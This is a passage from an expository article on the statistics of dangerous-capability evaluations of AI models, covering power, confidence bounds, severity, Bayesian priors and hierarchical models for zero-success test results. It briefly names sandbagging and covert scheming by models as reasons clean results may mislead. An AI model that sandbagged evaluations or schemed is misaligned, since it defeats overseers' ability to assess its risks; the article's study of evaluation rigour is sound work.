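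Bukkapatnam and Karuturi then apply their methods to published data and find that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the policy claims that accompany them. In the extreme case, an evaluation can be so small that its power is zero. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials, sees no successes and claims that the success rate is below 1%. A model with a rate of exactly 1% would produce no successes 37% of the time, so at an α of 5% no possible result could justify the claim, even for a model that could never succeed.

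An underpowered evaluation may still support a weaker claim. The same 100 clean trials are enough to reject any rate of 3% or more, and rejecting a rate of 5% or more takes only 59. Criticism of an evaluation therefore depends on the threshold the critic reads into the policy. Since many policies do not state a number, a developer could reply that it had a higher rate in mind, but it would then have to defend that rate.

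Neyman had made a similar complaint about science in general. He wrote that because textbooks neglected power, people carried out important experiments with little chance of detecting what they were looking for. He considered an experiment with an α of 1% and a power of 2% "not worth performing". He suggested changing the design, finding a more powerful test, accepting a larger α or collecting more observations. A larger α is the least attractive of these for an evaluator who regards the false pass as the worse error.

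### The upper confidence bound

An evaluator can also ask which success rates a clean result would reject, without fixing a threshold first. At an α of 5%, she rejects every rate at which a clean result has a probability below 5%. The largest rate that survives is the 95% upper confidence bound. It solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α, so

*p*upper = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives this bound as the zero-success case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard exact method from 1934. With 300 clean trials and an α of 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The bound is below the 1% threshold exactly when the test rejects the null hypothesis, because both come from the same equation. With 299 clean trials the bound is 0.997%, and with 298 it is 1.0002%.

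The limit of 3/*n* that Eypasch and colleagues recommended to surgeons is a shortcut for this calculation. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand had made it well known among doctors in 1983, and statisticians call it the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, or almost −3, and for small values of *x*, 1 − *e*⁻ˣ is nearly *x*. The rule always gives a slightly higher figure than the exact formula:

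| Clean trials | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% |

Many software packages report a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end. Its upper limit after 300 clean trials is 1.22%, and an evaluator who required the whole interval to lie below 1% would need 368 clean trials. The Wald interval, also common, is much worse. It is the observed frequency plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, and after a clean result the frequency and the standard error are both zero, so the interval has zero width whether there were 300 trials or three. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, criticises the use of the Wald interval on small sets of AI tests, and reports that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark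 papers contain any statistics.

#### What "95%" refers to

Dale stresses that a confidence level describes the procedure that generates the interval. If evaluators calculated the bound in many evaluations, it would be at or above the true success rate at least 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's success rate is below 0.99%, because in error-control statistics the success rate is a fixed, unknown number and only the data vary from one evaluation to the next.

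The bound can be correct more than 95% of the time, depending on the model. If the true rate is 1%, the bound from 300 trials is too low only when the run is clean, which happens 4.9% of the time. If the true rate is 0.5%, the bound is never too low, because even a clean run gives 0.99% and any success raises it. The 95% is therefore a worst-case guarantee. To turn it into a probability about one model, an evaluator would have to know how common each success rate is among models.

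Dale also uses confidence intervals to explain which claims a test can confirm. On his account, data confirm a hypothesis when the whole interval lies inside it, reject it when the whole interval lies outside it, and are otherwise inconclusive. A long enough clean run can confirm that *p* is below 1%, because that hypothesis covers a range of values. But no number of clean trials can confirm that *p* is zero, and so that the capability is absent, because the interval's upper bound approaches zero without reaching it.

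### Severity

Neyman and Pearson's rule ends with a decision to pass or fail the model. Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos wanted to use the same error probabilities to interpret the result after the data are in, through a measure called severity. Glymour gives the definition in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*: a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if, were it false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well.

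Take the claim that the success rate is below some value *p*₁. After a clean result, the only results that agree less well with it are those with at least one success. If the claim is false, the rate is *p*₁ or higher, and a success is least likely when the rate is exactly *p*₁. The severity of the claim is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*₁)ⁿ.

The same clean result tests different claims with very different severity:

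| Claim | Severity after 300 clean trials | Severity after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| *p* is below 2% | 0.998 | more than 0.999 |
| *p* is below 1% | 0.95 | more than 0.999 |
| *p* is below 0.5% | 0.78 | more than 0.999 |
| *p* is below 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| *p* is below 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| *p* is zero | 0 | 0 |

In the running example, the trials test the claim "below 1%" well. They hardly test "below 0.1%", because a model with a rate of 0.1% would still come out clean 74% of the time. The claim that the capability is absent has a severity of zero, because it would be false even at a rate of one in a trillion, which no feasible test could detect. Under the law of likelihood, by contrast, zero is the best-supported rate, but it is only slightly better supported than very low rates, so the two schools disagree less about this case than their rankings suggest.

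Severity is not the probability that a claim is true, so a severity of 0.26 for "below 0.1%" does not mean that the rate is probably above 0.1%. The opposite claim has a severity of zero, because a clean result agrees with it less than any other result could. The 300 trials give little reason to assert either claim.

#### Severity and the error rate of the plan

With a plan that allows no successes, the severity of a pass equals the number the evaluator calculated in advance. The two can differ when the plan allows more than one passing result. Suppose the evaluator runs 473 trials and passes any model with at most one success. A model with a 1% success rate has a 0.86% chance of no successes and a 4.12% chance of exactly one, so the plan fails such a model 95% of the time. That 95% describes the plan, so the evaluator would quote it whether she saw no successes or one.

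The severity of the claim "below 1%" depends on the number of successes. With one success, a less favourable result means two or more, and the severity is 0.95. With none, a less favourable result means one or more, and the severity rises to 0.99. For the claim "below 0.5%", the severities are 0.68 with one success and 0.91 with none. A developer who reports only "passed" discards this difference. When a test takes safety as the null hypothesis, the plan's 95% chance of detecting a dangerous model is called its power, which people often confuse with severity. The statistician Cosma Shalizi admits in his Bactra Review article on Mayo's 1996 book, *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, that he once thought they were the same.

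High power can also mislead people about which claims a result supports. *How not to turn power on its head* (Mayo, 2026) discusses a clinical trial with an 80% chance of reaching significance if the drug's effect is 1 unit. When the result just reaches significance, some medical researchers conclude that the effect is probably at least 1. Mayo replies that this is backwards, because if the effect were exactly 1, the trial would have given a larger result 80% of the time. The result is therefore poor evidence that the effect exceeds 1.

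The same mistake is possible with a gate. In the running example, a model with a success rate of 0.01% would pass 97% of the time, and a model with a somewhat higher rate would also nearly always pass. The claim that a passing model's rate is 0.01% or lower therefore has a severity of only 0.03. An evaluator might mistakenly accept that claim because the test is so powerful.

### Objections to severity

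#### Whether it adds anything to a confidence bound

A 95% upper bound supports the same claims that a clean result supports with a severity of 0.95. The correspondence holds at every level. The 78% upper bound is 0.5%, and the 26% upper bound is 0.1%. For the clinical trial, Mayo also gives each claim about the size of the effect a matching confidence level, so a critic can fairly say that severity is a new name for the confidence calculation.

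The psychologist Brian Haig defends severity in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019). He argues that researchers who report a single 95% interval treat all the values inside it alike, although the data have tested some of them much better than others. Researchers who assess severity report a series of intervals instead. After 300 clean trials, for instance, the 95% interval runs from zero to 0.99% and includes both 0.9% and 0.1%. The claim that the rate is below 0.9% has a severity of 0.93, compared with 0.26 for the claim that it is below 0.1%.

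Haig's point is about how people use the numbers, and anyone can report several confidence bounds without mentioning severity. For a clean result, all of these bounds follow from the number of trials, *n*, so a reader who knows *n* can calculate them. Severity is most useful when a developer makes a claim stronger than its threshold. If a safety report cites 300 clean trials and says that the model "almost never" succeeds, a reader can ask what rate the developer means and calculate the severity of that claim.

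Robert asks why a Bayesian ratio would not serve just as well. The question has some force for a clean result, because the schools use the same number. The quantity (1 − *p*₁)ⁿ is the probability of the data at the rate *p*₁, the p-value for the hypothesis that the rate is at least *p*₁, and 1 minus the severity of the claim that the rate is lower than *p*₁. The Bayesian Harold Jeffreys objected that p-values count results more extreme than the one observed, so a hypothesis can be rejected for failing to predict something that did not happen. This well-known objection does not apply to a clean result, because no result is more extreme than zero successes. It does apply after one success in 473 trials, where the p-value for a rate of at least 1% is 4.98% but the probability of exactly one success at a 1% rate is 4.12%.

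#### Whether it needs a specified alternative

Severity depends on what would have happened if the claim were false. Robert objects that this requires a probability model for the case where the claim is false, although Mayo criticises Bayesians for needing to specify all the rivals to a hypothesis. In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert (2013) adds that severity relies on someone's judgement of how large a difference matters.

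Within the simple model of independent trials, the first part of this objection has a good answer. To assess the claim "below 1%", the evaluator needs only the chance of at least one success if the true rate were exactly 1%, because that chance is higher at every other dangerous rate. The evaluator doesn't have to say how likely each dangerous rate is. Deciding what difference matters means setting the danger threshold, which a gate needs anyway. If a policy sets no threshold, severity cannot supply one, but the evaluator can publish the severity of several claims and let readers apply their own thresholds.

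The answer works less well for the claims that matter most to the public, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a virus". That claim could be false despite a clean result if the testers used poor prompts or the model was sandbagging, and the formula doesn't give the probability of a clean result in those cases. Mayo accepts that testers must separately audit their assumptions and check for biased selection before relying on the numbers. The severity of 0.95 therefore applies to a claim about the success rate in the test, and claims about the model's use after release need other evidence.

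#### Whether it improves with more data

Glymour's more technical criticism concerns what happens as the number of trials grows. Suppose the true success rate is exactly *p*₁ and an evaluator calculates the severity of the false claim that it is lower. Across repeated evaluations, the severity will be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, however many trials each evaluation contains. If a gate passes every model for which "below 1%" has a severity of at least 0.95, it will pass about one in twenty models at exactly 1%, even with a million trials. Glymour shows that this pass rate falls towards zero only if the evaluator raises the required severity as the number of trials grows.

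Severity does have this property, but an error-control tester would expect it, because she has fixed the rate of false passes at 5% and can lower it whenever she likes. Extra trials help with models that are not exactly at the threshold. Moving from the 300-trial plan to the 473-trial plan raises the chance of passing from 22% to 32% for a model at 0.5%, and lowers it from 0.23% to 0.08% for a model at 2%. Glymour's result does give developers a reason not to treat a severity of 0.95 as more impressive because it came from a larger evaluation.

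#### Whether long-run rates matter for one release

A developer releases a particular model once. Robert considers the long run an idealisation because it relies on an endless sequence of identical trials that nobody will carry out. The developer's rule working well on average would be little comfort if the model turned out to be dangerous.

Neyman had often met this objection and thought it rested on a misunderstanding, because the long run can consist of different tests of different hypotheses. He imagined a sequence of problems, from astronomy to highway traffic, in each of which the tester chooses her own α. The rate of the more important error, rejecting a true null hypothesis, will then be close to the average of the chosen values. Suppose that, over many years, half of all gates give a model at their threshold a 5% chance of passing, and the other half give it a 1% chance. About 3%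 of the models at those thresholds will pass. A regulator who oversees many developers has good reason to care about this figure.

His reply assumes that the errors in different tests are largely unrelated. If many developers copied the same weak elicitation method, their gates could all miss the same capability, and the average would misrepresent the risk. The reply also offers little to someone who fears a single catastrophe. She can demand a smaller α, but moving from 5% to 0.1% at a 1% threshold requires 389 more trials, as the table of zero-success plans shows. Robert would prefer to derive the boundary between acceptance and rejection from the losses each wrong answer would cause. Neyman and Pearson agreed that consequences should affect the balance, but in their 1933 theory the investigator judges them informally.

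Mayo and the statistician David Cox gave a different reply, which Robert quotes. They argued that a low error rate matters in a single case because of what it shows about the source of the data. If this model's true success rate were at least 1%, it would very probably have succeeded at least once in 300 trials, and it did not. That reasoning concerns the model under test and would hold even if nobody ran another evaluation.

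Neither reply gives the probability that the model is dangerous, and Mayo does not regard this as a defect. In *Why Pearson Rejected Neyman-Pearson Philosophy* (1996), she argues that critics want such a number because they are attached to a view of statistical inference as deductive logic with degrees added, not because they have found error-control methods unproductive in science. But someone deciding whether to release a model may want that probability, and to calculate it they must say how likely it was, before the trials, that the model was dangerous.

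## The Bayesian reading of a clean result

Bayesians calculate the number that the error-control school declines to give, the probability that this model is dangerous. For them, a probability measures how strongly someone should believe a claim given what she knows, so it can apply to a single model. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising it when a result comes in:

posterior odds of danger = prior odds of danger × likelihood ratio.

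The prior and posterior odds describe the evaluator's belief before and after the evaluation. The likelihood ratio is the one from the evidential reading, written with the dangerous hypothesis in the numerator, so a clean result in 300 trials multiplies the prior odds by 0.049, or 1/20.4.

Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in exactly 1% of trials and a safe one never succeeds. An evaluator who sees a 10% chance of danger starts with odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.049 gives odds of 0.0054, which is a probability of 0.5%. Other starting points lead to very different conclusions:

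| Prior probability of danger | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.0054 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.049 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.44 | 31% |

The clean result divides everyone's odds by 20.4. An evaluator who starts at 90% has 81 times the odds of one who starts at 10%, before and after the trials. Both should worry less than they did, but the result doesn't settle their disagreement.

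### A prior over every success rate

A model's success rate can be any number from 0 to 1, so a fuller analysis spreads the prior over the whole range. After 300 clean trials, the evaluator multiplies the prior weight on each rate *p* by (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The calculation is easiest with a beta prior with parameters *a* and *b*, whose weight at *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). After *n* clean trials, the posterior is also a beta distribution, with parameters *a* and *b* + *n*.

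The uniform prior, with *a* = *b* = 1, gives equal weight to every rate. After 300 clean trials, it leaves a probability of 0.99³⁰¹, or 4.9%, that the rate exceeds 1%. This is close to the gate's rate of false passes only because of this choice of prior. The Jeffreys prior, with *a* = *b* = ½, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and lowers the probability to 1.4%. An evaluator who has no idea of the rate's order of magnitude might give equal weight to each tenfold range between one in a million and 1, and the probability is then 0.17%.

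| Prior | Probability that *p* exceeds 1%, before | The same, after 300 clean trials | Expected success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99% | 4.9% | 0.33% |
| Jeffreys | 94% | 1.4% | 0.17% |
| Equal weight per power of ten | 33% | 0.17% | 0.04% |

An evaluator who adopts the uniform prior, which looks neutral, begins almost certain that the model is dangerous, because 99% of the range lies above the threshold.

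The expected rates in the table differ by a factor of more than seven. If the model had succeeded 30 times in 3,000 trials, the same priors would have given 1.03%, 1.02% and 1.00%. A success rules out a rate of zero and makes very low rates improbable, so those data would limit the rate from below as well as above, whereas a clean result limits it only from above. Rates of 0.01% and 0.0001% both make a clean result at least 97% probable, so it barely changes the evaluator's relative belief in them. Even 3,000 clean trials would leave the three expected rates differing by a factor of five.

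The prior also has to specify how often a dangerous model would succeed. Suppose an evaluator puts 50% on a success rate of zero and the other 50% on a rate of exactly 1%. A clean result in 300 trials then leaves a 4.7% probability that the model is dangerous. If she instead spreads the second 50% evenly over rates from 1% to 2%, the probability falls to 1.5%, and if she spreads it from 1% to 100%, it falls to 0.016%. A model that often succeeds would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 300 trials, so most of the remaining probability is on models just over the threshold.

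### Where a prior can come from

A developer's earlier models are one source for the prior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a software company whose method had met its safety target in all *n* previous products. Someone who began with no idea how reliable the method was should give the next product a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting the target. By this rule, if a developer's eight previous models were all below the danger threshold, the ninth would have a 10% chance of being above it.

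Littlewood and Strigini warned that such forecasts can fail because there are few past cases or because the new product is too unlike the old ones. They knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Forecasts about AI are harder still because a developer usually knows only that its earlier models passed, not that they were safe.

The rule also assumes that the ninth model is no more likely than the others to be dangerous. Engineers of safety-critical systems try to make something like this true by changing as little as possible between versions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, base claims about a system partly on the belief that it improves on an earlier one. The assumption is harder to justify for dangerous capabilities, because newer models are usually more capable, and a model that is better at programming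 or biology is generally also better at their harmful uses.

She can estimate this roughly from capability trends. Suppose the previous model succeeded in 0.3% of trials and the rate has been tripling with each generation. The forecast for the new model is 0.9%, just below the threshold, and since such forecasts are uncertain, a prior of nearly 50% would be reasonable. After a clean result, the probability of danger would still be almost 5%, compared with 0.5% for a model with a 10% prior. Bringing a 50% prior down to the same 0.5% would take 519 clean trials, and a 90% prior would take 738.

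Earlier evidence can still raise confidence after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a 2026 paper on autonomous vehicles, considers a vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer adverse scenarios. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raises a cautious assessor's confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and the gain then levels off. But this vehicle moves to an easier setting, which is the opposite of testing a stronger model.

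Experts can also supply a prior directly. Schad and Vasishth (2019), in *The posterior probability of a null hypothesis given a statistically significant result*, suggest that they give a range, because few people can honestly give a single figure. In their example, a researcher is 95% sure that the prior probability of a hypothesis lies between 83% and 97%.

An evaluator can check a prior by calculating which results it predicts. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing this before seeing the data. Under the uniform prior, the chance of a clean result in 300 trials is 1 in 301, so an evaluator who would not have bet 300 to 1 on at least one success does not hold that prior.

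### The limits of failure-free testing

Engineers faced the problem of interpreting clean results decades ago, when they began using software to control aircraft and nuclear plants. They wanted to show that failures were extremely rare, but often their only evidence was a series of tests with no failures. The same mathematics applies to dangerous capabilities, with a model's success in place of a software failure.

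A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from each system held to this standard, so the requirement was not excessive. But nobody could confirm by testing that a system met it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait over 1.1 million years, on average, for one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

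Some engineers hoped to avoid the wait by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

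Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. They showed that an observer with no prior knowledge, who has watched a system run for some period without failure, should give it only an even chance of running for the same period again. The uniform prior gives almost the same result for AI trials. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is

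(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 300 clean trials, the chance that another 300 will be clean is 50%. If users attempt the dangerous task 10,000 times after release, the chance that none succeeds is 2.9%.

A stronger claim requires a stronger prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude, after a thousand hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. She needs almost all of that confidence before the test begins. A good record for the company's earlier products helps, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to help dramatically. They also noted that Bayesian and classical results usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is extremely strong.

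Many AI evaluations are quick, which gives evaluators an advantage over the engineers. Butler and Finelli found that the waiting time depends on how many inputs a system receives in use and how fast testers can supply them. A system that received one input a month in use, and could be tested on ten inputs a second, would take only 16 days to test. Automated tasks resemble this case, unlike an uplift trial with eight weeks of laboratory work, and a developer can often run enough of them for a threshold of 1% or 0.1%.

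Looking back on their 1993 paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that fast computers had made very long tests feasible, so the limit was now often whether the test equipment and the scoring could be trusted. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a safety claim, given doubts about the evidence and assumptions behind it. They also saw advantages in recognising that some evidence bears on the probability that software is perfect. Good design and formal proof mainly give reasons to think that a program has no faults, which is a different claim from one that it fails less than once in a million hours.

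In AI, the corresponding belief is that *p* = 0. If an evaluator gives this belief a probability of 80%, the chance that no user ever succeeds is at least 80%, however many try. But she needs a reason for the belief other than a count of failed attempts. One reason might be that the task requires equipment the model cannot operate or knowledge it demonstrably lacks.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

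Few evaluators could defend a complete prior, with a weight for every possible success rate, but many could defend one or two statements about it. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from those statements and assumes the worst about everything else. Reliability researchers developed it for safety-critical software that had run without failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early version. It started from "the inevitability of uncertainty", meaning that an assessor can rarely be sure a safety claim is true.

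The assessor first states a partial belief. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives a typical example, in which she is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure from some unsafe state is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors are consistent with this belief. The method updates all of them on the test results and reports the least reassuring answer.

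Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that a model's success rate is at most 0.1%, and will say nothing more. She wants to know the largest probability, consistent with that belief, that the rate is 1% or higher after 300 clean trials. The worst prior makes the clean result as improbable as possible if the model is safe, and as probable as possible if it is dangerous. It therefore puts the 90% at exactly 0.1%, where the chance of a clean result is 74%, and the remaining 10% at exactly 1%, where the chance is 4.9%. The posterior probability of danger is

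(0.1 × 0.049) / (0.1 × 0.049 + 0.9 × 0.741) = 0.73%.

No prior that fits her belief gives a higher figure. If she had been only 50% confident that the rate was at most 0.1%, the figure would have been 6.2%.

This method needs a gap between the rate in her stated belief and the threshold. Suppose she is only 90% confident that the rate is below the 1% threshold. The worst prior then puts 90% of the probability just below 1% and 10% at 1%. Clean results are almost equally likely at either rate, so the probability of danger stays at 10% however many trials the model fails. A developer that uses this method therefore has to justify a belief that the rate is well below the threshold.

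The worst prior also depends on the question. If the same evaluator asks how likely the next attempt is to succeed, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a success rate of about 0.45%, because a model with a higher rate would probably have succeeded during the trials. Under this prior, the next attempt has a 0.11% chance of success. Before the trials, the chance was 10.1%, because the worst prior could put the 10% on a model that always succeeds. Strigini (2023) explains the improvement by saying that even if a system belongs to "the unlucky 10%", a long record of safe operation shows that it cannot be very bad.

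According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the worst-case priors are not meant to describe what the assessor believes. As she adds more statements, the range of possible priors narrows and the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, because proving a very low accident rate by driving alone takes an infeasible number of miles, while optimistic priors can make too few miles look sufficient.

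Conservative methods can also allow for trials that are not independent. Suppose an evaluator sees a 5% chance that her 300 trials are so alike that they all share one outcome. If the model's rate is 1%, the probability of a clean result rises from 4.9% to 9.6%, and a 50% prior on that rate falls only to 8.8%. More trials of the same kind could never bring it below 4.7%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that a conservative assessor's confidence eventually falls as failure-free runs accumulate. An extremely long clean run is improbable at any fixed rate above zero if the trials are independent, but much less so if they are near-copies, so the run can become evidence that the trials are alike.

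### Tasks that differ in difficulty

Real evaluations contain many tasks, and some may be much harder for the model than others. An evaluator can account for this with a hierarchical model, which assumes that each task has its own success rate and that these rates come from a common distribution. She estimates the rates and the distribution together, so results on one task inform the estimates for the others, and estimates for tasks with little data move towards the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. If she analysed each task separately, she would learn little about any of them from ten attempts each, and if she treated all the attempts as trials of one task, she would hide the differences between tasks.

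HiBayES, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations. Luettgau and colleagues designed it for cases with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, since a single attempt at a complex task can cost hundreds of dollars. They also wanted to improve decisions near a threshold. If a policy sets the danger level at 25% correct answers, a score of 24.9% should be barely more reassuring than 25.1%, and a full posterior gives the probability that the true rate is above or below the threshold.

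In one demonstration, four models were run on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model succeeded either every time or never. A statistical model with one shared success rate cannot produce this pattern, so the analysis used a separate rate for each task.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can make a clean result much weaker evidence. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 tasks with ten attempts each. If a dangerous model has a 1% chance of success on every attempt, the chance of a clean result is 4.9%, as before. But suppose instead that the model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest. Repeated attempts then add no information, and the result is clean whenever the model can solve none of the 30 tasks. The chance of that is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so a clean result would lower a 50% prior probability that the model is dangerous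 only to about 43%.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, express the general point as a formula. Let *M* be the number of tasks, *N* the number of attempts at each, τ² the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and *p*ᵢ the true rate on task *i*. The variance of the average score is

(τ² + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*N*) / *M*.

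More attempts per task shrink the second term but not τ², so only more tasks can reduce the uncertainty due to τ². Milletarì and Kundu add that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks. An evaluator who can run 300 trials will therefore usually learn more from 300 different tasks than from 30 tasks repeated ten times.

When the model succeeds on none of the tasks, the data provide almost no information about how much the tasks differ, so a hierarchical model's answer depends largely on the evaluator's prior for τ². *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a related point about comparing groups of results that have no models or tools in common. A hierarchical prior will still produce an estimate, but it cannot supply the missing evidence. An evaluator can do better by including easier versions of the dangerous tasks, on which the tested model sometimes succeeds,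 or results from other models on the same tasks.

The laboratory trial with novices shows both the benefit and the risk of pooling. Because so few people had completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all five laboratory tasks after seeing the results, allowing for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that AI assistance multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, given the model and the prior. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

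A developer who looked only at the main outcome might have reported no uplift, but the pooled analysis suggests that some uplift is more likely than not. Much of the evidence for this comes from the cell culture task, where 69% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Whether results on cell culture are informative about producing a virus is a biological question. Hong and colleagues also chose the analysis after the trial, so their estimate is better used as a prior for the next trial than as a conclusion about this one.

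### Objections to priors

The oldest complaint about Bayesian methods is that the answer depends on whose prior is used. In the table at the start of this section, the same trials support both 0.5% and 31%, depending on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues reply that Bayesians at least have to write down their assumptions, so that others can criticise them. This is a fair point, but readers still need a way to choose a prior.

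Reporting a range is more useful. If informed estimates of the chance of danger run from 5% to 30%, a clean result in 300 trials lowers them to between 0.3% and 2.1%. An evaluator can also work backwards and report the prior a reader would need to reach a given conclusion. For example, concluding after the trials that the probability of danger is below 1% requires a prior of 17% or less. Readers can then judge whether 17% was reasonable for this model without accepting someone else's prior.

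The complaint becomes more serious when the developer chooses the prior. A developer that starts at 0.5% and runs no trials ends up about where a more worried evaluator does after 300 clean ones. A developer acting in good faith can also be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong a safety assessment can be before a system operates. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident rates "are so often wrong" and stresses that human wickedness is not the issue.

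A regulator or outside evaluator can respond by fixing a sceptical prior before testing begins. With a prior of 50%, for example, most of the reassurance would have to come from the developer's evidence. Conservative inference gives similar protection, although someone still has to check its starting belief. Under a sceptical prior, safe models need more trials, and for a rare harm the number needed may be impractical. The evaluator would then conclude that testing alone cannot show that the model is safe, as Littlewood and Strigini concluded about aircraft software.

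Another objection is that these probabilities look more exact than they are. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) discuss arguments that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe by covertly pursuing its own goals. They expect that any numerical probabilities produced with current methods "would very likely be miscalibrated", meaning that events given a 1% chance would not happen 1% of the time. They still divide the risk into the probability that the system can scheme, the probability that it will if it can, and the probability that scheming then causes an unacceptable outcome. They find this division useful for organising an argument even without numbers.

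Littlewood and Strigini knew respected practitioners who rejected probabilities for software faults because they thought such numbers encouraged self-delusion. They answered that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that the calculation is useful if it reveals how little confidence a test can justify. Their answer is persuasive for a clean result, provided the evaluator does not report a single posterior to two decimal places. "Between 0.3% and 2.1%, for priors between 5% and 30%" is less impressive than "0.54%", but it shows how much of the conclusion came from the trials and how much from the prior.

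## Mistakes that come from mixing the readings

A likelihood ratio, an error rate and a posterior probability measure different things, but researchers often calculate one and interpret it as another. Textbooks have encouraged this since the 1950s by presenting two rival kinds of statistical test as a single method.

### How textbooks merged two tests

The older kind is the significance test, which the statistician Ronald Fisher popularised in the 1920s. The researcher states a single null hypothesis and calculates the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that hypothesis is true. Fisher treated a small p-value as evidence against the null hypothesis. Hubbard and Bayarri (2003), in *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)*, point out that he never specified an alternative hypothesis, so power had no role in his method. Neyman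 and Pearson's test needs two hypotheses and error rates fixed in advance, and it ends in a decision. For Neyman, accepting a hypothesis meant only choosing one action over another, whatever the researcher believed.

In *Mindless statistics*, Gigerenzer (2004) uses the term "null ritual" for the method that psychology textbooks made by combining Fisher's approach with Neyman and Pearson's. The researcher sets up a null hypothesis of no difference, specifies no alternative, rejects the null if the p-value is below 5%, and does the same in every study. The single hypothesis comes from Fisher, and the yes-or-no decision comes from Neyman and Pearson. But Fisher came to reject any fixed 5% level, and Neyman and Pearson wanted researchers to set the error rates by weighing the consequences of errors. One successful textbook author, who said he was a Bayesian himself, told Gigerenzer that he had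 removed his chapter on Bayesian statistics because his publisher wanted a single recipe.

*The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson* (2025) disputes this history, arguing that psychologists' practice follows Fisher alone because Neyman and Pearson's framework never caught on among them. Even if that is true of psychology, "hybrid" fairly describes many AI uplift trials. Their designers often fix an error rate and calculate power beforehand, as Neyman and Pearson taught, and then treat the p-value as a measure of evidence, as Fisher did.

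Combining Fisher's method with Neyman and Pearson's does the most damage when a result is not significant. Under the rule in Fisher's 1935 textbook, a researcher draws no conclusion from such a result. Neyman and Pearson would let her act as if there were no difference, but only if she had designed the test so that it would probably detect a difference if one existed. Under the hybrid, she can skip that step and still conclude that there is no difference.

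### "No significant uplift" read as "no uplift"

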